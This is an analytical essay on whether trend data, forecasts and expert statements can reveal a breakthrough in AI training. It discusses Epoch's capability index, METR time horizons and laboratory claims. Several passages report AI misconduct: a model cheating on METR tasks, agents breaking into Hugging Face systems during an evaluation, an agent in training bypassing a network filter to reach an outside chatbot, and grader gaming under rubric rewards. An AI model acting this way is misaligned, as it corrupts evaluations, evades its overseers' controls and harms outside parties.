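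Deleting the agent's notes, as Cloos and colleagues did, would help show where a skill is stored. If the skill disappears, it was in the notes, and if it survives in a new session with no history, the weights must have changed. The difference affects the likely timing of a breakthrough, though users may not care about it. Note-taking already works to some extent, and any new model or harness could improve it. Lasting weight updates in a large deployed model would first require solving forgetting, which the published work on continual backpropagation has not done.

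False alarms are likely because a better harness can raise scores without any change in the model. Memory features in products are also weak evidence, since an agent can remember a user's preferences without getting better at its work. Ordinary use would provide more convincing evidence if companies were reluctant to replace an agent with a year of experience because it did much better work than a new copy of a stronger model.

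## Trend lines of released systems

In the public scores of released systems, a sudden advance in training would appear as one release far above the trend line of earlier ones, while self-generated training would make the line steeper. Models score close to 100% on many individual tests within a year or two, so people looking for either pattern mostly use two longer series. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score, and METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks an agent can complete.

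### One score from many tests

The ECI condenses more than fifty benchmarks into one number per model, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data. The calculation estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, using models that took several of the tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a smaller index for mathematics that works on the same principle. It gives a model's chance of answering a question correctly as

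P = 1 / (1 + e^(-a(θ - b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 50% of the time. A model three units above the difficulty succeeds 95% of the time, and one four units above succeeds 98% of the time. Easy questions therefore hardly distinguish two strong models, and the top of the scale depends on a few hard tests.

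The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. It also recalculates every score as it adds models and tests, so an older model's score can change by several points.

Epoch AI measures the trend using models that had the highest score of their kind on release. In its data from 1 September 2026, reasoning models had raised their record by 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without reasoning had raised theirs by 6 points a year.

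### How far ahead o1 was

In that edition, the highest score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or 3.0 points a year. Six months later, o1 scored 142.7, a gain of 12.7 points that would have taken more than four years at the earlier rate.

The four-year figure is fragile because it depends on GPT-4's exact score, which has changed between editions. The table repeats the calculation for three editions, with o1's score at 142.7 in each.

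| GPT-4's score | Points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Time needed for 12.7 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 125.8 (an earlier edition) | 3.3 | 3.8 years |
| 126.2 (September 2026) | 3.0 | 4.2 years |
| 122 (November 2026) | 6.3 | 2.0 years |

GPT-4 was also unusually good for its time, so measuring from it makes progress in the following months look slow. A line through all ten record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, is a safer baseline. Epoch AI's line reaches 134.3 on the day OpenAI released the full o1. The model scored 8.4 points above that, which equals about 16 months of progress at the old rate. This is more than the ten months implied by Epoch AI's estimate of o1's gain in effective compute, but far less than four years.

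o1 was also outside the range in which Epoch AI would expect 90% of new records to fall, which ran from about 129 to 139. The first reasoning models, three months earlier, were not. o1-mini scored 136.6, about eight months ahead of the line but still inside the range. Someone who watched only this chart could not have distinguished it from an ordinary good release. Epoch AI also calculated the ranges later, with the help of models that did not exist in September 2024, so an observer at the time would have known even less.

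Progress since then has been fast but regular. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, close to the new trend. Although Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, it was less than two points above the trend line, or about six weeks ahead by this measure.

### When the trend changed

Epoch AI estimates that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

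The early date could mean that something other than reasoning models started the acceleration, or it could come from the shape of the fitted line. A continuous line with one bend can't jump, so if the record jumped and then rose faster, the bend that fits best will come before the jump. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models show how large this effect can be. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, and the gap grows by nearly 8 points a year. If we extend both lines backwards, they meet in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model was available.

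In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a definite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added one more release and repeated the test. It did this for the ECI, METR's time horizons, the mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on the first three measures. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. This result held when the researchers filled in the days between releases to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress. Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data show that progress sped up but not whether it has kept speeding up since.

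WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike most recent RL training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a moderate change could have gone unnoticed.

### How large a jump has to be

On 3 September 2026, the trend for reasoning models was at 165.3 and the top of Epoch AI's expected range was at 170.8. A single release had to be about 5.5 points, or nearly five months, ahead of the trend to stand out. Another 16-month advance like o1's would be visible at once, but a three-month advance would look like ordinary scatter.

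A record above the top of the range is still not proof of a breakthrough, because the range is set so that about one new record in twenty will exceed it by chance. Reasoning models set 13 records in 21 months. At that rate, a year of ordinary progress has roughly a one in three chance of producing at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. A second record above the range, from a different company, would be much more convincing.

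A change in the rate of progress takes longer to detect than a sudden jump. If the pace had doubled in September 2026 and Epoch AI had kept comparing new records with its old forecast, they would typically have exceeded the top of the forecast range after about six months. If the pace had risen by only half, this would have taken about fifteen months, because the range also widens further into the future.

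A possible break from the trend appeared in November, when Globaia's chart showed a record score of 174 for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's September forecast for mid-November was 168.0, with a range of 164.5 to 174.1. If the scores were comparable, Fable 5.2 would be about five months ahead of the forecast and almost exactly at the top of its range. But the 174 comes from a later edition, which lowered GPT-4's score to 122, and the same recalculation may have stretched the top of the scale.

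Fable 5.2's results vary by test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 69.9% on a coding test, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1 and 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra. On a test of business workflows, it came second to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The most striking result was in controlling a simulated two-armed robot, where the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. According to the article, the model's robot skills extend to tasks it never explicitly trained on. Broad transfer would produce results like this across many fields, but this is a single test in one field.

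### How METR measures time horizons

The ECI has no natural unit, which makes it hard to relate to work, whereas METR's time horizon is measured in hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length of the task is the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a falling S-curve to the agent's success rate against task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

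An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks also have clearer instructions than most jobs and are checked automatically. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

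The horizon has grown exponentially, from about two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026. Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the current growth at about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of compute spending, for much the same reason as Ord.

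### Why a jump could disappear in the noise

If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 8 in a year. METR can't measure each model precisely at current task lengths, so it could miss a jump worth a whole year of progress. The table converts the uncertainty for four models into months of progress at this doubling rate.

| Model | Central estimate | Interval | Top divided by bottom | Width in months of progress |
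|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 75–350 min | 4.7 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5–66 h | 13 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5–55 h | 6.5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the runs in which it cheated | 71 h | 13–11,400 h | 877 | 39 |

METR called the first of these results on trend. The interval is consistent with that but can't confirm it. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on the Claude Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left that could set an upper limit on its result. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the table suggests, because all the models attempt the same tasks and share some of the error.

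The main problem is a lack of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. METR now warns that time horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If the trend were at 16 hours, a model one year ahead of it would have a horizon of 128 hours, more than three working weeks, and METR would have almost no tasks long enough to test it.

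*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a study of how the model performs without writing out its reasoning, ran into a similar shortage. The researchers added imaginary benchmarks of longer problems and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. That assumption is reasonable for a model that can't write out its reasoning and does badly on some much shorter puzzles, but it makes the estimate depend partly on how many failures the researchers assumed.

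Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with its usual software. R&D World reports that the horizon was 11.3 hours under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure. Counting the same attempts as successes raised it to over 270 hours. The difference between the two rules is equivalent to about eighteen months of progress, and METR did not consider any of the results robust.

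RL may also have weakened the link between task length and difficulty, on which the method depends. In *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that Claude models sometimes did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and suspected that heavy training with verifiable rewards was the cause. That seems plausible, since a long task that resembles the training environments could be easier for an agent than a short unfamiliar one. Most GPT models fit the curve fairly well, according to the same discussion, so RL in general can't be the whole explanation.

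METR added no new model to its public chart between early May and August 2026, and Globaia's copy of the data in November still ended in April. For now the series can't show whether agents have jumped ahead.

### Jumps produced by the measure

A trend line sometimes jumps even though the underlying ability has improved steadily. Suppose an agent must get 100 steps in a row right to finish a task. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes 37% of its attempts. At 99.5% per step it finishes 61%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. A gain of less than one percentage point per step turns an unreliable agent into one that a company might trust.

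Time horizons remove some of this distortion, but they can make small changes look even larger. At the same three levels of reliability, the agent has a 50% chance of completing about 69, 138 and 693 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times longer, so an error rate that halves every few months is enough to make the horizon grow exponentially.

Researchers had a similar argument about pre-training. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models performed at about chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called such abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of score had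 created many of these jumps. In arithmetic, for example, the usual score gives no credit unless every digit is right. When they instead counted the wrong digits, performance improved gradually with model size.

The reply gave good reason to distrust sudden jumps in all-or-nothing scores, but the jumps still matter, because a customer who needs the right total can't use an answer with only four of five digits correct. Smoother scores are most useful as an early warning, as partial credit was in the puzzle experiments of Sun and colleagues.

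Combining companies' figures can also make growth appear to accelerate. The combined revenue of leading AI companies (without Google's Gemini) grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). But OpenAI had been growing at a fairly steady 3–4x a year and Anthropic at about 10x. The total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger share of it.

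The combined revenue of several companies can grow faster each year even when no company's own growth rate rises. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5x a year, and another starts with 1 and grows 10x a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1x in the first year, 4.9x in the second and 6.4x in the third. Revenue would be useful evidence of a break in the trend only if the fastest-growing company began to grow faster.

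### Series that point in different directions

Narrower series give conflicting evidence about 2026. In May, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that recent models were ahead of the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. Cyber tasks suit RL unusually well because a program can check whether an attack worked, so gains on them may not extend to other work.

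By contrast, the technology writer Ramez Naam concluded in September, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, that performance on research tasks taken from OpenAI's real work had stayed flat. If both conclusions are right, agents improved quickly where success is easy to check and much less on the research that would speed up AI development. But the two series cover different tasks and models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

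For its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic divides the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rates Claude's part in each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general request and a person approves the result. According to Globaia, the share of work that Claude led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 3%, 12%, 14% and 22% in the following months, and 26% in August. None of the work was fully automated.

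The shape of this curve also depends partly on how it is measured. A kind of task counts toward the 26% only once its rating passes a threshold, so many can be added in the same month if they were all just below it. The ratings are also imprecise near that threshold. Claude produced them, and they exactly matched the staff's ratings 59% of the time, although two staff members rating the same task agreed only 35% of the time. Even accurate ratings would only show who does the work, and the pace of progress could stay the same if the remaining human decisions were the bottleneck.

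The amount of code a company writes has the same weakness. Readers of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa pointed out that if half of the work is not coding, and every piece of code needs its share of that other work, even instant coding can at most double the amount of code. If output more than doubles, something else must have changed, and the code may be worth less. One reader said that their team now tested more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

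### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most important new evidence is METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR had access to the scores of unreleased models, data on training, and interviews with staff. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the company's models improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have improved by about 29 points a year since, which is 1.9 times the old pace (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged more broadly that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

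The estimate covers only Anthropic's models, and the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR added models from other companies. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, some of its rapid rise was catching up, and 1.4 is the better figure for the field. If the rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to these tests, 1.4 is too low.

The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. The blogger Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an estimate of 1.7x. METR's estimate is higher, mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR raised. The index covers easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate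 the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Writers at Scheme pointed out after the report appeared that a one-time jump would fit the data about as well as a lasting increase in the rate. The next few releases should help distinguish the two. If Anthropic's pace returns to 15 points a year, its models will be about seven points below the steeper line after six months, slightly more than the scatter of single records on the ECI.

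Public models will provide that evidence with a delay. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* says the pair of models released in November is a version of the second. METR had tested an early version of it that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The public record was therefore about two months behind and slightly understated what the company had.

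Staff estimates of their own productivity add little evidence. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and a speedup for one person does not imply an equal speedup for the company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

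### Separating RL from the other causes

Even a clear break in the trend would not prove that RL caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not produce Anthropic's acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the present speed-up comes from using AI in research, but that other causes played a large part in late 2025. AI assistance could have improved RL, pre-training or both. METR saw separate data on the two, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

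The 2024 break is just as hard to attribute to one cause. According to Epoch AI's April report, companies began to use more RL, let models write out their reasoning, and use more inference compute within the same few months. The ECI's two trend lines can't separate these causes. Epoch AI counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so anything else that changed around that time would also make the second line steeper.

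Comparisons between models built from the same base model come closer to isolating the effect of RL. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI in December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, built from the same base model, scored 139.7 a month later. The 6.6-point difference equals about a year of progress at the old rate, or just under six months at the new one. It still includes the effect of R1's longer answers. It may also understate RL's contribution, because V3 had learned partly from the output of an earlier version of R1.

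In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. Their scores differed by 5.7 points. A 15-point gap between two such versions, with both limited to the same number of tokens, would be much better evidence of a breakthrough in RL than a new record.

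## Forecasts and statements by experts and laboratories

A chart of released systems shows a jump only after it has happened. Researchers inside the companies see results months before release, and professional forecasters combine many kinds of evidence, so either group might give more warning than the chart.

### Why insiders may not see a jump coming

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that nobody should count on a clear warning. He was writing about AI with general human-level ability, but most of his argument applies to any large jump. He points out that even the people closest to a breakthrough have misjudged it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939, three years before he supervised the first chain reaction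 in uranium, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that it was impossible.

Yudkowsky argues that "fifty years" usually means "I don't see how to do it", which feels the same whether the solution is two years or decades away. Only people at the leading project, he says, know enough to tell the difference. Experts also tend to judge difficulty by their present tools. When he asked on Twitter how long it takes for something the whole field of neural networks can barely do to become a week's work for one graduate student, the most common answer was five years.

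One reader of the essay compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Just before the successful roll, the expected wait is still 20 rolls. Likewise, if breaks arrive at random once a decade on average, as in the calculation from the historical record, a well-calibrated forecaster will still expect to wait ten years on the day before the next one.

Yudkowsky picked cases where experts were wrong, so he can't use them to show how often experts are wrong. Some jumps, such as the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, were foreseeable from a trend. His account of a conference panel is more revealing. Several well-known researchers had agreed that general AI was far off, so he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two replied. One said that AI would not reach 80–90% on Winograd schemas,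 which test whether a system knows what a pronoun refers to. The best result was then 50–60%, and within months a new method reached about 70%.

Survey answers can also depend heavily on wording. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 researchers in which some were asked when machines could do every occupation and others when machines could do every task. The median answer was 121 years for occupations and 44 years for tasks. A reader suggested that the first group had just estimated dates for a series of single occupations, which may have pushed their final answer later.

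### Acting without an agreed alarm

Yudkowsky also expects that no sign will be clear enough for everyone to accept it. He compares this to a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. He thinks a fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially acceptable, and that AI will have no equivalent because people can always dispute what a new result means.

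Grace (2021) replied that alarms don't work this well even for fires. In a rerun of the experiment, people in a group stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. She doesn't predict whether AI will have an alarm, but she thinks people normally respond to danger as evidence builds up, discussion spreads and a few people risk looking foolish. In her view, embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it.

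The reaction to reasoning models looks more like Grace's description. No single event persuaded everyone, but specialists who tested o1 on its release saw evidence of the advance four months before the stock market reacted.

### Choosing warning signs in advance

A sign is more convincing if people chose it before it appeared. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for choosing signs in advance. The organisers ask experts what current methods can't do and turn each limitation into a milestone. The experts then draw an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first would make progress on the second possible. A milestone counts as a canary, or early warning sign, if many arrows leave it or if it is the only way to reach an important later milestone.

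To illustrate the method, they interviewed 25 experts about what machine learning still lacked to match humans at economically useful work. One of the resulting canaries was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and reuse it. Their map has arrows from flexible memory to continual learning and to revising old conclusions when new information arrives. Agents tested on Continual Learning Bench were bad at this kind of revision, so a large improvement at it would be a canary for a breakthrough in continual learning.

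The map is tentative because Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows without a group of experts. They also warn that progress after a canary could be too fast for anyone to respond, and that a good map might speed up AI by showing researchers what to work on. AI can also advance by a route that the map doesn't show. They expected both grammar and mathematical reasoning to depend on representations that keep the parts of a concept separate, but language models became good at both mainly through larger-scale training, without researchers first working out how to build such representations.

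Cremer and Whittlestone suggest a low threshold for calling something a canary, or early warning sign, because they consider a missed warning worse than a false one. A low threshold makes sense for a government deciding what to monitor, but it is less useful for estimating when a breakthrough will come, because it produces more false alarms.

A reliable method for checking work that people now have to judge would lead to many other advances in RL. In July 2025 OpenAI seemed to have found such a method.

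### The olympiad claim

That month an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists graded each proof. Willison quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who attributed the result to new general-purpose RL and greater inference compute, and said the method was not specific to mathematics. A program can't easily check a proof written in ordinary language, so many people concluded that OpenAI had found a way to reward work that can't be checked automatically.

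The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, said the same RL system was behind the olympiad result, a near win in a programming contest and the company's new general agent. The team was more cautious in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, saying it hoped the methods would work outside mathematics.

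Greenblatt's estimate of less than a quarter of a year's progress was for software agents. Programs can already check many of the software tasks that agents train on, so a better way of checking would help little with those tasks. He also doubted that a method for checking proofs would transfer to code. Redwood Research published his estimate two months after the contest, when outsiders had little information beyond OpenAI's own statements.

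The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was a poor test of new ability. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or lower. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest in May, and its specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 olympiad therefore had no problems at the difficulty where a moderate advance would show.

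The proofs contained no striking new ideas. In the first problem, a person can show in one sentence that removing a line along the side of a triangle leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra. According to Epoch AI, the real gain was reliability, because OpenAI's model had only one submission per problem and made no logical errors in the five it solved.

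Yudkowsky described a selection effect that fits this case, in which the first impressive tasks AI manages tend to be those whose difficulty people overestimated most. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned something about AI, but also that chess was easier than they had thought.

Other teams matched the result by different means. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* records the same score of 35 for Google's model, and the company Harmonic solved the same five problems with a system that writes formal proofs. Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used carefully designed prompts to make Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 check and improve their own proofs. If good prompting was enough, problems of this difficulty did not require a new training method. Epoch AI cautioned in August 2025 that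 nobody had independently verified an early claim of this kind for Gemini.

Press accounts that summer described OpenAI's advance as a "universal verifier", in which one language model researches and grades another's answers. This sounds like an extension of grading with rubrics, which many companies already used, and it carries the same risk that the trained model learns to get high grades without giving better answers. The accounts left out the technical details needed to judge how new the method was.

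OpenAI's later statements were more modest. In late 2025 Tworek promised a much better version of the olympiad model within months, but said it would fix only some of the limitations of current language models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*.

Trend data provide a rough test of Greenblatt's estimate. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released that November, to be on trend, though its measurement was too imprecise to detect a three-month gain. It is also unclear whether this model used the new method. Still, OpenAI's software agents did not show the much faster progress that some people had expected by the end of the year. AI systems have since become much better at mathematics, but OpenAI has not published how much of that improvement came from better checking.

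### What the current forecasts measure

The main dated forecasts from 2026 differ partly because they cover different general milestones. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a target for building an automated AI researcher. Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, had about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters on its two main questions about general AI by July. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records.

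| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI": one system that passes several tests, including learning the game *Montezuma's Revenge* | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "General AI": a harder set of tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median) |
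| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 (median) |

OpenAI's date is a goal, and the company gives no probability of meeting it. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. It based this claim on its own measurements, and *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

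The institute's dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the two answers together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the experts' overall even-odds date is later than that. The definition also makes the date later, because AI must excel in every such occupation, including the slowest to automate. A jump that made agents excellent programmers could bring OpenAI's goal closer but hardly change the institute's date. The harder Metaculus question has a similar problem because it depends partly on robotics.

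None of these milestones is an RL breakthrough, and nobody can work out the chance of one from their dates. Greenblatt considers full automation of AI research within three years unlikely if progress stays on trend, but gives it a higher probability overall because a massive breakthrough might happen first.

Two forecasters can publish the same probability of automation even if one considers a massive break more than twice as likely as the other does. Suppose the first sees a 26% chance of such a break within three years, and puts the chance of automation at 30% with a break and 5% without one. Her overall forecast for automation is 11.5%. The second sees only a 10% chance of a break but puts automation at 43% with one and 8% without, which also comes to 11.5%.

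Forecasts based on trends are limited in a related way, because they assume that advances will keep arriving at about the recent rate. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. Accounting for a break in that trend requires a separate estimate of how likely the break is and how large it would be. A forecasting question on whether a model will exceed Epoch AI's trend by a year, with answer length held fixed, would be much more informative about RL than another question about general AI.

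### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have often underestimated AI progress. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes Wei, whose doctoral supervisor asked him in 2021 to forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. He predicted a score of 30% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and thought other people were too optimistic, but by that date his own team had a gold-medal model. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert is also substantially underestimating progress.

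Predictions of a jump have tended to err in the opposite direction, by expecting progress too soon. Kokotajlo's comparison between XLand and GPT implied a jump by about 2023 that did not come. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt writes that he had found a case for very fast progress reasonably compelling at the start of that year. In that scenario, large increases in RL might have produced a time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was just over two hours. He later said that he had been too optimistic about such advances. Claude Opus 4.6 probably passed eight hours in February 2026, about half a year later than in the scenario.

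He may then have overcorrected and predicted progress that was too slow. In September 2025 he extrapolated that in three years agents would manage half of all month-long, easily checked software tasks. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 doublings from GPT-5's horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, agents would get there in 25 months, in September 2027, about a year earlier than he predicted.

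These are only a few cases, and people remember bold predictions better than cautious ones. Still, the cases suggest that most experts have underestimated the ordinary trend. On-trend progress keeps surprising them, so their surprise is weak evidence of a break from the trend.

### Pauses and unreleased models

Forecasters also have to allow for companies stopping work or withholding results. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported the following month that OpenAI had imposed a two-week pause on RL training intended for deployment. According to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it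 had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

Pauses of this length barely affect a long trend. At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two weeks of progress is 0.6 points, far too little to stand out. Anthropic's pause was also partial, and the company still finished training new models between August and October.

OpenAI's next pause was broader and followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that OpenAI would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The pause covered most of the work that RL for agents requires. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, so the length of the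 delay depended on engineering and security work as well as progress in RL.

The company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was allowed to do. Withholding a finished model hides a company's progress from the public. If a company releases nothing for six months while its models improve at 15 points a year, its next release will be 7.5 points better than its last. That improvement is exactly on trend for the release date, but it looks like a breakthrough to anyone who compares successive releases.

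Companies seldom reveal how much RL compute they use, so even if outsiders saw that a new model was far ahead, they might not be able to tell whether RL was the reason.

### Who benefits from a claim

Laboratories gain investors, customers and recruits when people believe they have made a breakthrough. Greenblatt points out that OpenAI also had strong reasons to promote the olympiad result to its own staff, so even an employee's sincere leak can be exaggerated. Investors repeat such claims. Sequoia Capital has invested in OpenAI, and its podcast *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* credits three people with achieving in two months what the entire field had pursued for years. The podcast's introduction leaves out how close other teams were.

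Laboratories sometimes have reasons to say less than they know, since describing a new method helps competitors and may attract regulators. Companies that sell training environments benefit when people believe that more environments will bring a jump in capability. A critic who has long argued that RL is inefficient also has a reputation to protect, and Yudkowsky's claim that no warning will come supports his case for starting safety work immediately.

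These incentives affect how much weight each statement deserves, though they don't show that anyone is wrong. Tworek's admission that the new model would fix only some limitations is more credible than his promise of a much better version, because the admission did nothing to help his employer. Greenblatt works for an organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI and would probably get more attention by predicting a sudden jump, so his argument against one also deserves some extra weight. OpenAI's pauses set the company back, which suggests that its concern was genuine. But it was worried about agents escaping its controls, which they can do without any breakthrough in training.

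Researchers are excited about new ideas even in ordinary years, and Redwood Research adds that a lack of such ideas would be a sign of a slowdown. An insider's statement that a big advance is coming is therefore weak evidence that progress will exceed the trend. A statement that names a test, a score and a date is much more useful, because outsiders can compare it with the trend beforehand and check the result afterwards.
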